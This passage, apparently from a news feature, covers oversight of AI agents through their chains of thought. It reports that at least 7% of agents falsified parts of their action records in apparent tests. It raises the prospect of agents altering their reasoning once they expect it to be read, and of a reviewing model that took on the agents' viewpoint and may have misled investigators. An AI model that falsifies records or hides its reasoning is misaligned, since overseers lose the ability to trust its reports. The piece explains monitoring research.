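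The agents' reasoning was in one respect a better record than the list of their actions. At least 7% of the agents had falsified small parts of that list, in what appeared to be tests, but Wijk and colleagues saw little interest among agents in altering the reasoning. That might change if agents expected people to read it.

OpenAI said in August that it was expanding its monitoring of chains of thought, and with Astra's release it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of the model with tools. Its overview also calls for ways to audit models that don't rely only on reading their reasoning. Outside researchers often have less access to that reasoning. Most of the commercial models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested supplied only a summary of it, or nothing.

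Even complete access may not be enough when there are many agents, as a forum reader warned Christiano in 2023. The Hugging Face investigators had to review more than 70,000 messages and files, along with many records that were millions of tokens long. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the material, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. They also could not rule out that it had misled them, since it was one of the two models under investigation.
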